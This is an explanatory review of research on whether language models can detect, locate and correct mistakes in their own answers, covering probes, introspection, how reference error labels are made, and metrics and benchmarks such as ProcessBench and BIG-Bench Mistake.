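# Measuring whether a language model knows where its own mistakes are

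## Detecting, locating and correcting a mistake

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a long answer that is mostly right but has a few mistakes, which usually read as smoothly as the rest. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). People who rely on such work would like the model to point out its mistakes. To test whether it can, researchers take a signal from the model, such as a mark on a sentence or a stated confidence level, and compare it with the actual errors. This comparison can easily mislead, because a model can score well simply by marking whatever looks difficult as doubtful.

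Suppose someone asks a model for a short life of Albert Einstein and gets ten claims back (the example is invented):

1. Albert Einstein grew up in Munich.
2. He studied at the polytechnic in Zurich.
3. In 1902 he took a job at the Swiss patent office in Bern.
4. In 1905 he published the special theory of relativity.
5. In 1911 he became a full professor in Vienna.
6. He completed the general theory of relativity in 1915.
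7. Astronomers reported evidence for it from a solar eclipse in 1919.
8. He received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity.
9. In 1933 he settled in the United States.
10. He died in Princeton in 1955.

Claims 5 and 8 are wrong. The professorship was in Prague, and the prize was awarded especially for his work on the photoelectric effect. The base rate of error, the share of all parts that are in fact wrong, is therefore two in ten.

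### Three abilities

Error detection means saying whether an answer contains a mistake, so "yes" is enough for the Einstein answer. Error localization means saying which claims are mistaken, here claims 5 and 8. Error correction means supplying the right information, here Prague and the photoelectric effect.

A model can detect a mistake without locating it. It might correctly judge that an answer contains a mistake, then mark claims 3 and 10 when the mistake is elsewhere. If lists of this kind usually contain a mistake, the model could make that first judgment almost without reading the answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the wrong step in a student's solution to a school mathematics problem, even when given a reference solution. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested whether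 models could locate the first logical mistake in simple reasoning tasks, where human annotators had marked most of the mistakes. The annotators agreed almost perfectly. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, reports that the best model reached 52.9% accuracy.

Those models date from 2023, and localization has improved a great deal since. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for errors in the reasoning of other models, and a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, confirmed 42 of the 48 locations it audited. GPT-6 Astra had also proposed a repair for each error, but only 33 of the 42 repairs held up, so in nine cases it located the error without correcting it. Models can also locate errors in their own reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote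 out their reasoning in separate steps. The larger ones mostly pointed at or near the first wrong step, while the smaller ones more often overlooked it.

A model can also correct mistakes that it fails to detect. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 grade-school mathematics problems each and collected the wrong solutions. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to be incorrect. When asked to check its work and fix any errors, it reached the right answer in 43 of the 148, probably by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions to be incorrect and corrected 45. Its high detection score may not mean that it can tell wrong solutions from right ones, because the score covers only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%.

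Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, also looked at right answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and then checked each of its answers. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it has some ability to detect its errors but misses most of them. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had first reported an error. The study doesn't test locating an error separately from detecting it, because that requires answers with several parts and these were single short answers.

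Once they do, successful correction depends heavily on getting the location right. Tyen took the location of the mistake from the labels, had the model rewrite that step and continue from there, and found that this repaired more answers than it spoiled. Li instead supplied the location that the model had guessed. Corrections then fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. For the third model, DeepSeek-Chat, they rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few to mean much. One plausible explanation for the falls is that the guesses were poor. A model that wrongly believes claim 3 is the mistake may spoil a correct claim and leave the error about Vienna uncorrected.

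A model can point to the sentence that contains an error even if it can't tell that sentence from a correct version, and this isn't quite localization. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single sentence. One note in each pair contained an injected error, which an experimenter wrote into the text, as opposed to a natural error, which a model made itself. The models saw the notes one at a time, and 13 of the 15 judged both notes correctly in a smaller share of pairs than random guessing would. Yet when a model called both versions wrong, the evidence it cited on the faulty note usually included the faulty sentence. In the Einstein answer, such a model would mark claim 8 whether the claim gave relativity or the photoelectric effect as the reason for the prize. It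 has found a place where an error would matter, and it would get full credit on a test that contained only faulty answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software adds either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the process repeats. The probability of a longer phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the text before that token.

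In claim 5, after "he became a full professor in", the model might have given Vienna a probability of 0.34, Prague 0.31 and Zurich 0.12. In claim 8, it might have given the wording about relativity 0.9. These figures, like the answer, are invented, but they show how a model can be nearly undecided about one error and almost certain of another. A token may get a low probability because the model is unsure of the fact, or only because there were several good ways to phrase it.

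Behind the probabilities lies the model's internal activity. For each token the model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. In Gemma 3 27B the list has 5,376 numbers and there are 62 layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the revision as addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + perceptron update

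The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text. The perceptron update transforms the hidden state at each position separately, and is often where the model retrieves a stored fact. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into probabilities for the next one. Hidden states in earlier layers can carry information that never shows up in those probabilities.

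A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a claim is wrong, from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a successful probe shows which information the hidden states contain or make easy to extract. The model may not use that information. Kumaran and colleagues found positions in the text where a probe could predict Gemma's verdict on its own answer, but where intervening on the activity did not affect the verdict.

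A model can give four kinds of evidence about its errors. A flag is a mark the model puts on part of its output to label it as wrong. Researchers score flags by precision (the share of flags that fall on real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that get a flag). Token confidence is a score that researchers compute from the probabilities the model gave to tokens as it wrote them. A stated judgement is what the model writes when someone asks about its work, either a verdict or a stated confidence such as "80% sure". Internal activity is the model's hidden states, which researchers read with probes. These four can disagree. For the Einstein answer, token confidence could be low at claim 5 while the model flags nothing and, if asked, writes that it is 95% sure of everything.

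### Two readings of "knows"

Suppose the flags fall only on claims 5 and 8, and the model does equally well over thousands of answers. On a weak reading of "knows", the model knows where its mistakes are, because its signals match them. The strong reading also requires that the signals match because the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that an outside observer of its input and output lacks.

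The distinction comes out of a dispute about introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" conception, on which a model introspects if it describes one of its internal states accurately and that state helped to cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected with a story about a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reports, correctly, that they have a fever, and the fever did cause the report, but anybody in the room could have read the same number. Song and colleagues therefore ask for more: the model's route to the information must be more reliable than any route open to a third party at the same or lower computational cost. (The weak reading asks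 for less than even the lightweight conception, since it requires no causal link at all.)

Looking inside the model doesn't by itself make a probe evidence for the strong reading, nor are flags and stated judgements necessarily limited to supporting the weak one. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) treat a hidden state as a mixture of public and private information. The public part consists of features of the question that any model could extract, such as its topic, while the private part is specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved the fact from memory. A probe that predicts errors may use only the public part. Telling the two apart takes special tests, and the results so far are mixed. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

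The source of the signal matters even to someone who only wants to know which claims to check, because the signal may rest on difficulty cues. These are features of the question or text that predict error for most models and that any reader can see. Claim 5 has such a cue. It concerns a minor appointment more than a century ago, and a reader who has seen models get such details wrong would doubt it without any help from the model. Claim 8 involves a famous man, prize and theory, and nothing about it looks hard. A signal built on difficulty cues will flag claim 5, which the reader already doubted, and pass claim 8, which the reader may then trust more than they would have with no signal.

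Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how large this blind spot can be. They asked two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the question. They measured this dependence by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and seeing how far the output shifted. A large shift meant the answer drew on strong associations with the subject. Their example is a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. They then tested how well several signals separated each group of errors from correct answers. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5.

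| Signal (Llama 3 8B) | Errors with a weak tie to the subject | Errors with a strong tie to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Best probe on hidden states | 0.93 | 0.69 |

A subject's popularity indicates only how difficult a question about it is. This works very well for detecting errors, except when the error is strongly associated with the subject, where popularity doesn't help at all. Token probability fails in the same way. Strongly associated errors, like the Obama one, are also concentrated where few people would think to check. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

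The probe does somewhat better than the other two signals but is still weak on these errors, partly because the sorting selects errors that depend on the subject about as much as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues offer the more general explanation that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something stored, and that a false association can be as strong as a true one. If so, even real privileged access would not be enough for claim 8, because a model could accurately detect how firmly it recalled "relativity" and wrongly take that as a sign that the answer was right.

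A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the right answer stored. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then changed the wording around each question until the model got it wrong. In 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the setting, the model gave the wrong answer with high certainty. If claim 8 is an error of this type, the model has the correct answer, the photoelectric effect, stored, and a signal that drew on it could catch an error that no difficulty cue would. Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically on such cases, and these beat general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

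## Deciding where the mistake actually is

To score a model's flags or a probe's output, researchers need a reference, which is a record of the parts of the answer that are actually wrong. Whoever makes it must decide how large a part is and, where one mistake leads to another, which of them to mark. The same flags can get very different scores depending on these decisions. The reference can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically unsound.

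### How large a part is

Claim 5 of the Einstein answer puts his professorship in Vienna instead of Prague. A reference could mark the whole claim, the entity "Vienna" (entities include names, dates, places and citations), or only the tokens that spell it. The choice changes the base rate of errors, which is 20% for claims but only roughly 5% for words (about five of the answer's 91).

Tokens give the most exact location for a mistake, but that location is hard to agree on. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the three frontier models that supplied the reference agreed less often on the token position of an error than on which separately written thought was wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that the phrase "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last two digits. A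 detector that flagged just those digits would locate the error exactly but miss most of the marked tokens if the reference covered the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring whole entities, giving each one the highest score of any of its tokens.

Entities have fairly clear boundaries, and an annotator can look them up. But checking entities can miss relational errors, in which every entity is real and only the link between them is false. In claim 8, for example, the prize and the theory are both real, but the prize wasn't for the theory. An annotator who asked only whether each entity exists would mark this claim correct. Obeso and colleagues therefore told their automatic annotator to judge each entity in its context, and it sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Marking the longer phrase catches the relational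 error, but a high score on any token in the phrase then counts as finding it, including a token in the academy's name.

A claim is the natural unit for a relational error, but marking a whole claim as wrong doesn't show which details are wrong or how many. If claim 5 also had the wrong year, it would still count as one error. Annotators usually have to rewrite a text to split it into separate claims, and the claims then no longer line up with the tokens whose probabilities or hidden states researchers want to test.

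In mathematics, the usual unit for locating a mistake is the reasoning step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, warn that step boundaries imposed from outside can split the reasoning into incomplete pieces, so they have the model mark the end of each thought as it writes. Detectors built for different units are also hard to compare. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, took a model trained to score whole steps, gave every token the score of its step, and compared the result with token-level labels. On one set of mathematics problems, this model got an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 35 out of 100, while their own token-level detector got 65. Some of that gap probably comes from the conversion. If 5 tokens in a 40-token step are wrong,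 a detector that correctly flags the step has a token-level precision of 12.5%.

Mistakes in code are hard to mark line by line because a bug may spread over several lines or consist of a missing line, such as an omitted check for empty input, which leaves no text to mark. Min and colleagues let a single mark cover a whole block. Human raters gave the marks on code 4.40 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.69 for mathematics and science. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to unclear boundaries within blocks of code.

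### When one mistake leads to others

Suppose Maria is 30 and her son is 6, and the question is in how many years she will be three times his age. The answer is six. A model writes:

1. Maria is 30 now.
2. Her son is 16 now.
3. In x years they will be 30 + x and 16 + x.
4. She will then be three times his age, so 30 + x = 3(16 + x).
5. Multiplying out gives 30 + x = 48 + 3x.
6. Rearranging gives 2x = −18.
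7. So it will happen in −9 years.

The model misread the son's age at step 2. Steps 3 to 7 follow correctly from that, but the answer in step 7 is absurd.

Under the first-error rule, the reference marks only step 2. Yeadon and colleagues use this rule and target the earliest step that asserts something false, even if the model later corrects it or it doesn't affect the answer. Tyen and colleagues also had annotators stop at the first mistake, so they didn't have to judge correct deductions from a false premise.

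The all-errors rule requires that judgement. *AudioProcessBench (2026)*, a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, but not if it only restates or organizes existing content. Steps 3, 4 and 7 would be wrong, while steps 5 and 6, which only rearrange an equation, could be counted as right or wrong. Min and colleagues' criteria don't settle whether step 7 is wrong, because under one of them annotators mark both an error and any further error it causes, while under another they mark a later step only if it adds an independent mistake.

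The originating-error rule selects the error that is the source of the failure. *LongRCA Bench (2026)*, which covers long tasks carried out by AI agents, defines this as the earliest decisive error that is still unrepaired at the end. *InT (2026)* similarly uses the first "critical" error, meaning one that breaks the line of reasoning and is never recovered from. In Maria's case, the originating error is step 2, which is also the first error.

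The table gives the scores for three sets of flags, using a strict all-errors reference that marks every step from 2 to 7.

| Steps flagged | First or originating error (step 2) | All errors (steps 2 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 17% |
| 7 | precision 0%, recall 0% | precision 100%, recall 17% |
| 2 to 7 | precision 17%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |

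Under the all-errors rule, a model that finds the misreading scores no higher than one that only notices that −9 is a strange answer. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn whether a model knows where it went wrong. The other two rules give these two models different scores, but they penalize a model for flagging everything that depends on the misread age, even though doing so is reasonable.

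The first error and the originating error differ when an early mistake does no harm. If step 1 had also included the false claim that 30 is a square number, the first error would be in step 1, and a model that flagged only the misreading would get no credit under the first-error rule. Among 237 physics solutions by frontier models, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 that reached the right answer despite an error. In eight, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the answer. Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer.

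Models, like people, may notice an absurd result rather than the mistake that caused it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how a checker that reads forward can accept a plausible wrong step and flag a problem only later, when its consequences appear. They tested this on arithmetic puzzles of increasing depth with injected errors. A forward checker's score fell from 99% on the smallest puzzles to 47% on the largest. The score of their method, which also checks whether each step supports the next, fell from 98% to 57%. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models working with token positions placed the error later than the reference did in 58% of cases.

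Even with the rule fixed, people disagree about how to apply it. The near-perfect agreement among Tyen and colleagues' annotators was on simple tasks chosen to have unambiguous mistakes. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. They disagreed most about how to treat ideas the model had tried and dropped.

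### Natural and injected errors

An experimenter who injects an error knows exactly where it is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs? (2026)* describes injecting one error into each correct solution, because natural errors were too hard to control, and then checking by hand that each solution contained only one error.

However, injected errors may not resemble the ones models make. In the invented figures for claim 5, the model gave Vienna a probability of 0.34, so it could easily make that error itself. An experimenter might instead insert Lisbon, which the model gave almost no probability, and token confidence would immediately expose the error. An injected error may also clash with the text after it. If someone changed only the son's age to 16 in a correct solution, step 3 would still say 6 + x. *Self-Correction Bench (2025)* guards against such clashes in its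 injected mathematics errors by checking that they carry through to a wrong answer. Other injected errors, such as a changed digit in a date the model never knew, can be harder to spot than natural ones.

A model might also react to an injected passage because the passage doesn't look like the model's own writing, without noticing that it is false. *Sleight of Word Benchmark (2026)* cites earlier work in which models could partly distinguish their own outputs from text an experimenter had supplied as theirs. One control would be to inject true statements the same way and see whether the model flags those too.

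Natural errors do not always avoid the problem, because they may come from a different model. *Self-Correction Bench* includes genuine mistakes by a language model, but not necessarily by the one it tests. Making injected errors closely resemble natural ones is not enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models (2025)* took 100 solutions in which a model had made a multiplication mistake and drew 10,000 injected alternatives for each. Nearly all the natural mistakes appeared among these alternatives, yet training on injected errors failed to produce self-correction.

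It is hard to say whether natural or injected errors are easier to locate overall, because other things usually change along with the type of error. Wang and colleagues' method found the first error in 68% to 81% of faulty solutions when the errors were natural, and in 27% to 42% when they were injected. But the natural errors were in grade-school mathematics and the injected ones were in medical reasoning, so the difference in subject could easily explain the gap.

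### What an imperfect reference does to a score

Checking every entity in a long factual answer by hand takes too long. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, extract the entities and label each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. They counted the last two labels as errors. A human annotator then checked 50 entities and agreed with the automatic label for 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

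That check covered only entities the automatic annotator had extracted, so it couldn't reveal errors the annotator had overlooked. Obeso and colleagues therefore injected 904 errors into 100 passages adapted from Wikipedia. The annotator caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

These rates may sound tolerable, but they can badly distort a score. Take 1,000 entities of which 10% are wrong, and suppose that the same rates hold:

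| | Reference marks as wrong | Reference does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Actually right | 142 | 758 | 900 |
| Total | 223 | 777 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 wrong entities. The reference marks 81 of these as errors, so the detector's measured precision is about 81%. But the reference contains 223 supposed errors in total, so the detector's measured recall is only 81/223, or about 36%.

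Recall falls most when errors are rare, because false marks on the many correct entities then outnumber the real errors. If half the entities were wrong, the perfect detector's recall would be 84%, with precision still at 81%.

The calculation treats the 19 missed errors as if the annotator had labelled them as correct. But in the audit, the annotator never extracted them, and it gave the right label to every injected error it did extract. Obeso and colleagues score only extracted entities, so their test would not count such errors. The perfect detector would then have 100% precision, and its recall would still be 36%.

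A detector that copied the annotator, mistakes included, would score 100% on both measures, even though 142 of its 223 flags would be on correct entities. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from the same annotator, so there is a real risk that the probes learned its mistakes. When they had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test answers, the probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01. That is somewhat reassuring, but Claude Opus 4 and the annotator come from the same developer and may well make the same mistakes. Obeso and colleagues also expect natural errors to be harder to verify than errors in Wikipedia text, so the true rates could be worse than those in the audit.

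### References made by a panel of models

Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but it requires a rule for combining their marks when they disagree. Suppose two models each mark ten tokens as wrong, and seven of these are the same. If the reference keeps only the seven shared tokens, each model has a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 82. If it keeps all 13 tokens that either model marked, each has a precision of 100% and a recall of 77%, for an F1 of 87. Neither model scores 100 under either rule, and a third model that was right about every token might score below both.

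Min and colleagues had GPT-5 and o3 mark errors in mathematics solutions, averaged their marks for each token, and counted a token as wrong if the average was above 0.5. On the faulty solutions, each model got an F1 of only 79 to 88 against this joint reference, and even these scores are inflated because each model had helped to make the reference. A new detector as good as GPT-5 would probably not score much more than the mid-80s, so the 65 that Min and colleagues' own detector got is closer to a realistic maximum than a comparison with 100 suggests.

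Agreement doesn't guarantee that the panel is right, since its members can overlook the same error. Min and colleagues' test includes only solutions with marked errors and solutions with no marks and a correct final answer. It leaves out solutions with a wrong answer in which neither model found an error, so it misses some of the errors that are hardest to find. Human raters gave the marks on mathematics and science an overall score of 4.63 out of 5, but they were judging existing marks with another model's help, and people may approve a location they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

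In a stricter comparison by Yeadon and colleagues, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 independently labelled all of them and then debated the results. The physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. On the 19 solutions where the physicists' label, the models' label and the final reference label were all the same step, the models under test located the error 38% of the time on average, compared with 26% over all the faulty solutions. Disputed labels may explain part of the difference, though errors that everyone places at the same step are probably also easier to find.

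## Flags scored against actual errors

Researchers can count a model's hits and misses by comparing its flags with a reference. Suppose a model flags claims 3, 5 and 7 of the Einstein answer, and the real errors are claims 5 and 8. The model has found one error, missed one and raised two false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 1 (claim 5) | 1 (claim 8) | 2 |
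| Actually right | 2 (claims 3 and 7) | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

### Precision, recall, specificity and F1

One of the three flags falls on a real error, so precision is 33%, and one of the two real errors has a flag, so recall is 50%. Specificity is the share of correct parts that the model leaves unflagged, here 6/8 or 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, works out as follows:

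F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / 0.83 = 40%

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so excellent recall can't make up for terrible precision.

Accuracy, the share of claims the model sorts correctly, is a poor measure when errors are rare. This model sorts seven of the ten claims correctly, but a model that flags nothing would sort eight correctly while missing both errors.

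If a model places its flags at random, its precision will on average equal the base rate, here 20%, however many flags it uses. A precision of 33% is better, but with three flags it could easily be luck, because three random flags would hit at least one of the two errors 53% of the time.

Some studies can report precision but not recall. The audit of GPT-6 Astra's work described earlier gives a precision of 87.5%, but it covered only the places GPT-6 Astra had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many errors went unflagged.

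F1 also depends heavily on the base rate of errors. When two of the ten claims are wrong, flagging all ten gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 33%. If eight were wrong, flagging all ten would give an F1 of 89%. Some researchers therefore use balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall and specificity. The model that flagged claims 3, 5 and 7 has a balanced F1 of 60%. A model that flags everything always gets zero, because its specificity is zero.

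### Credit for near misses

In Maria's age problem, the model misread her son's age at step 2 of 7. A checker that flags step 3 scores zero if only the exact step counts. That seems harsh, because step 3 repeats the wrong age and anyone who looked there would probably find the mistake, so researchers often accept flags within one or two steps of the error.

The tolerance also raises the score for random guessing. A random guess has a 1 in 7 chance of naming step 2 exactly (14%), a 3 in 7 chance of landing within one step (43%), and a 4 in 7 chance of landing within two (57%). A score with a tolerance is therefore hard to interpret without the score for guessing at the same tolerance.

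Another option is to measure how far off the model was and in which direction, which an exact-step score ignores. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* takes the step the model named, subtracts the step that was actually wrong, and divides by the number of steps. Naming step 7 in Maria's problem gives (7 − 2)/7, or +0.71. Models tended to name a step well after the error when students had misunderstood the question, and slightly before it when a quantity was missing or superfluous. Calculation slips showed no such pattern.

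The usual measure for flags on stretches of text is their overlap with the errors marked in a reference. Suppose a model flags "full professor in Vienna" in claim 5 and the reference marks only "Vienna". The flag covers the whole error, so recall is 100%, but only one of its four words is wrong, so precision is 25% and F1 is 40%. A stricter measure divides the number of words marked in both the flag and the reference by the number marked in either, which gives 25%. The loosest rule counts any overlap as a hit.

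### Tests on solutions written by other models

BIG-Bench Mistake, a test that Tyen and colleagues built in 2023, contains 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 produced on five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. A model had to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there was none. GPT-4 achieved the best overall result, 52.87%, by judging each step separately with a yes or no. Its result was 39.8% when it was given a single question about the whole piece of reasoning.

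When models judged each step separately, they were more likely to report a mistake in flawless reasoning. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

Newer models do far better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent, beside GPT-4's results for a single question.

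| Task | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

On average, o3 scored 83.7% and GPT-4 39.8%.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the same exercise to harder mathematics in *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, mostly to competition problems, and had experts mark the earliest error in each. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. This makes the labels more reliable but may also remove some of the hardest cases.

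The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must identify the exact first error, and its accuracy on faultless solutions, where it must say that there is no error. Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, although it isn't the F1 of precision and recall. The table gives some results, in percent, for the grade-school part of the test.

| Model | Faulty solutions | Faultless solutions | F1 |
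|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.5 | 100.0 | 26.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 93.2 |

Llama 3 8B flagged nearly everything as wrong, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged very little. A simple average would give Qwen2.5-Math-7B 58%, but the harmonic mean is only 26.8%.

Other tests don't have this protection. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, reports the share of runs in which the model's first flag matches the reference. A run without errors counts as a match if the model flags nothing. If half the runs had no errors, a model that never flagged anything would score 50% on this measure but zero under the ProcessBench formula.

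In the original ProcessBench study, o1-mini had the highest overall F1, at 87.9. Strong open models later came close to the maximum score. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, scored them in three ways, giving credit for the exact step, for a step next to it, or just for noticing that a faulty solution had an error. They also built a harder test, OPV-Bench, from solutions by stronger models. The differences between the scores show where gpt-oss-120b went wrong when its answer was decided by majority vote over eight attempts.

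| Result for gpt-oss-120b | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 84.7% | 57.9% |
| One step off | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Further off | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Wrong about whether there was an error | 3.8% | 24.4% |

In three quarters of the failures on ProcessBench, the model correctly judged the solution faulty but put the error in the wrong place. In more than half of those on OPV-Bench, it failed to detect any error, so accepting near misses in location wouldn't turn them into successes. Wu and colleagues think ProcessBench is easier because its solutions come from models that don't reason at length and so make more elementary mistakes.

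*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests error detection in frontier models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems. It has 200 solutions averaging about nine steps, of which about four are wrong, partly because any step that follows from a mistake also counts as wrong. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured a balanced F1 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. These figures imply a specificity of about 90%, so its main weakness was missing errors. Flagging every step would give a balanced F1 of zero but an ordinary F1 of about 59, not so far below Opus's 71.

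High scores on these tests show that a model can find the mistake in a supplied solution, but not that it knows about its own mistakes. A good mathematics teacher would also score well, with no access to the processing of the model that wrote the solution. A test of self-knowledge has to at least give models their own work.

### Locating errors in the model's own reasoning

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* did this with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. They answered questions from six benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, word problems, common sense and graduate-level science. The researchers, Samanta and colleagues, call their method Thought-ICS (for "iterative correction sampling"). It runs in a loop:

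1. The model writes its solution one thought at a time and marks the end of each thought.
2. An answer key, or in some experiments the model itself, judges whether the final answer is right.
3. If the answer is judged wrong, the model reads its numbered thoughts and names the first one with an error.
4. The software deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

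In one example, a model was asked how fast some particles must travel for two thirds of them to reach a detector before decaying. It got the answer wrong and flagged step 10 as the mistake. It rewrote the solution from there and got the same wrong answer. It then flagged step 6, where it had set up an inequality backwards, and solved the problem after restarting from step 5.

The main measure comes from step 4 of the loop. The text that the model keeps is a clean prefix if it contains no error, which happens whenever the model flags the first error or any step before it. In the example, the first attempt kept steps 1 to 9, which included the backwards inequality, and the second kept a clean prefix of five steps.

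The reference came from three other models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini), which independently picked the first wrong step. All three picked the same step in 51% of cases, and their picks were within one step of each other in 74% and within two in 85%. When the picks differed, the researchers used the earliest. This makes the test stricter, because a clean prefix must then end sooner. But the three models agreed exactly in only about half the cases, so an exact match with the reference is a fairly noisy measure.

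The models produced clean prefixes in 60% to 80% of cases when they had written separate thoughts, but in 30% to 45% when they had written ordinary continuous reasoning and located the error by quoting the faulty passage.

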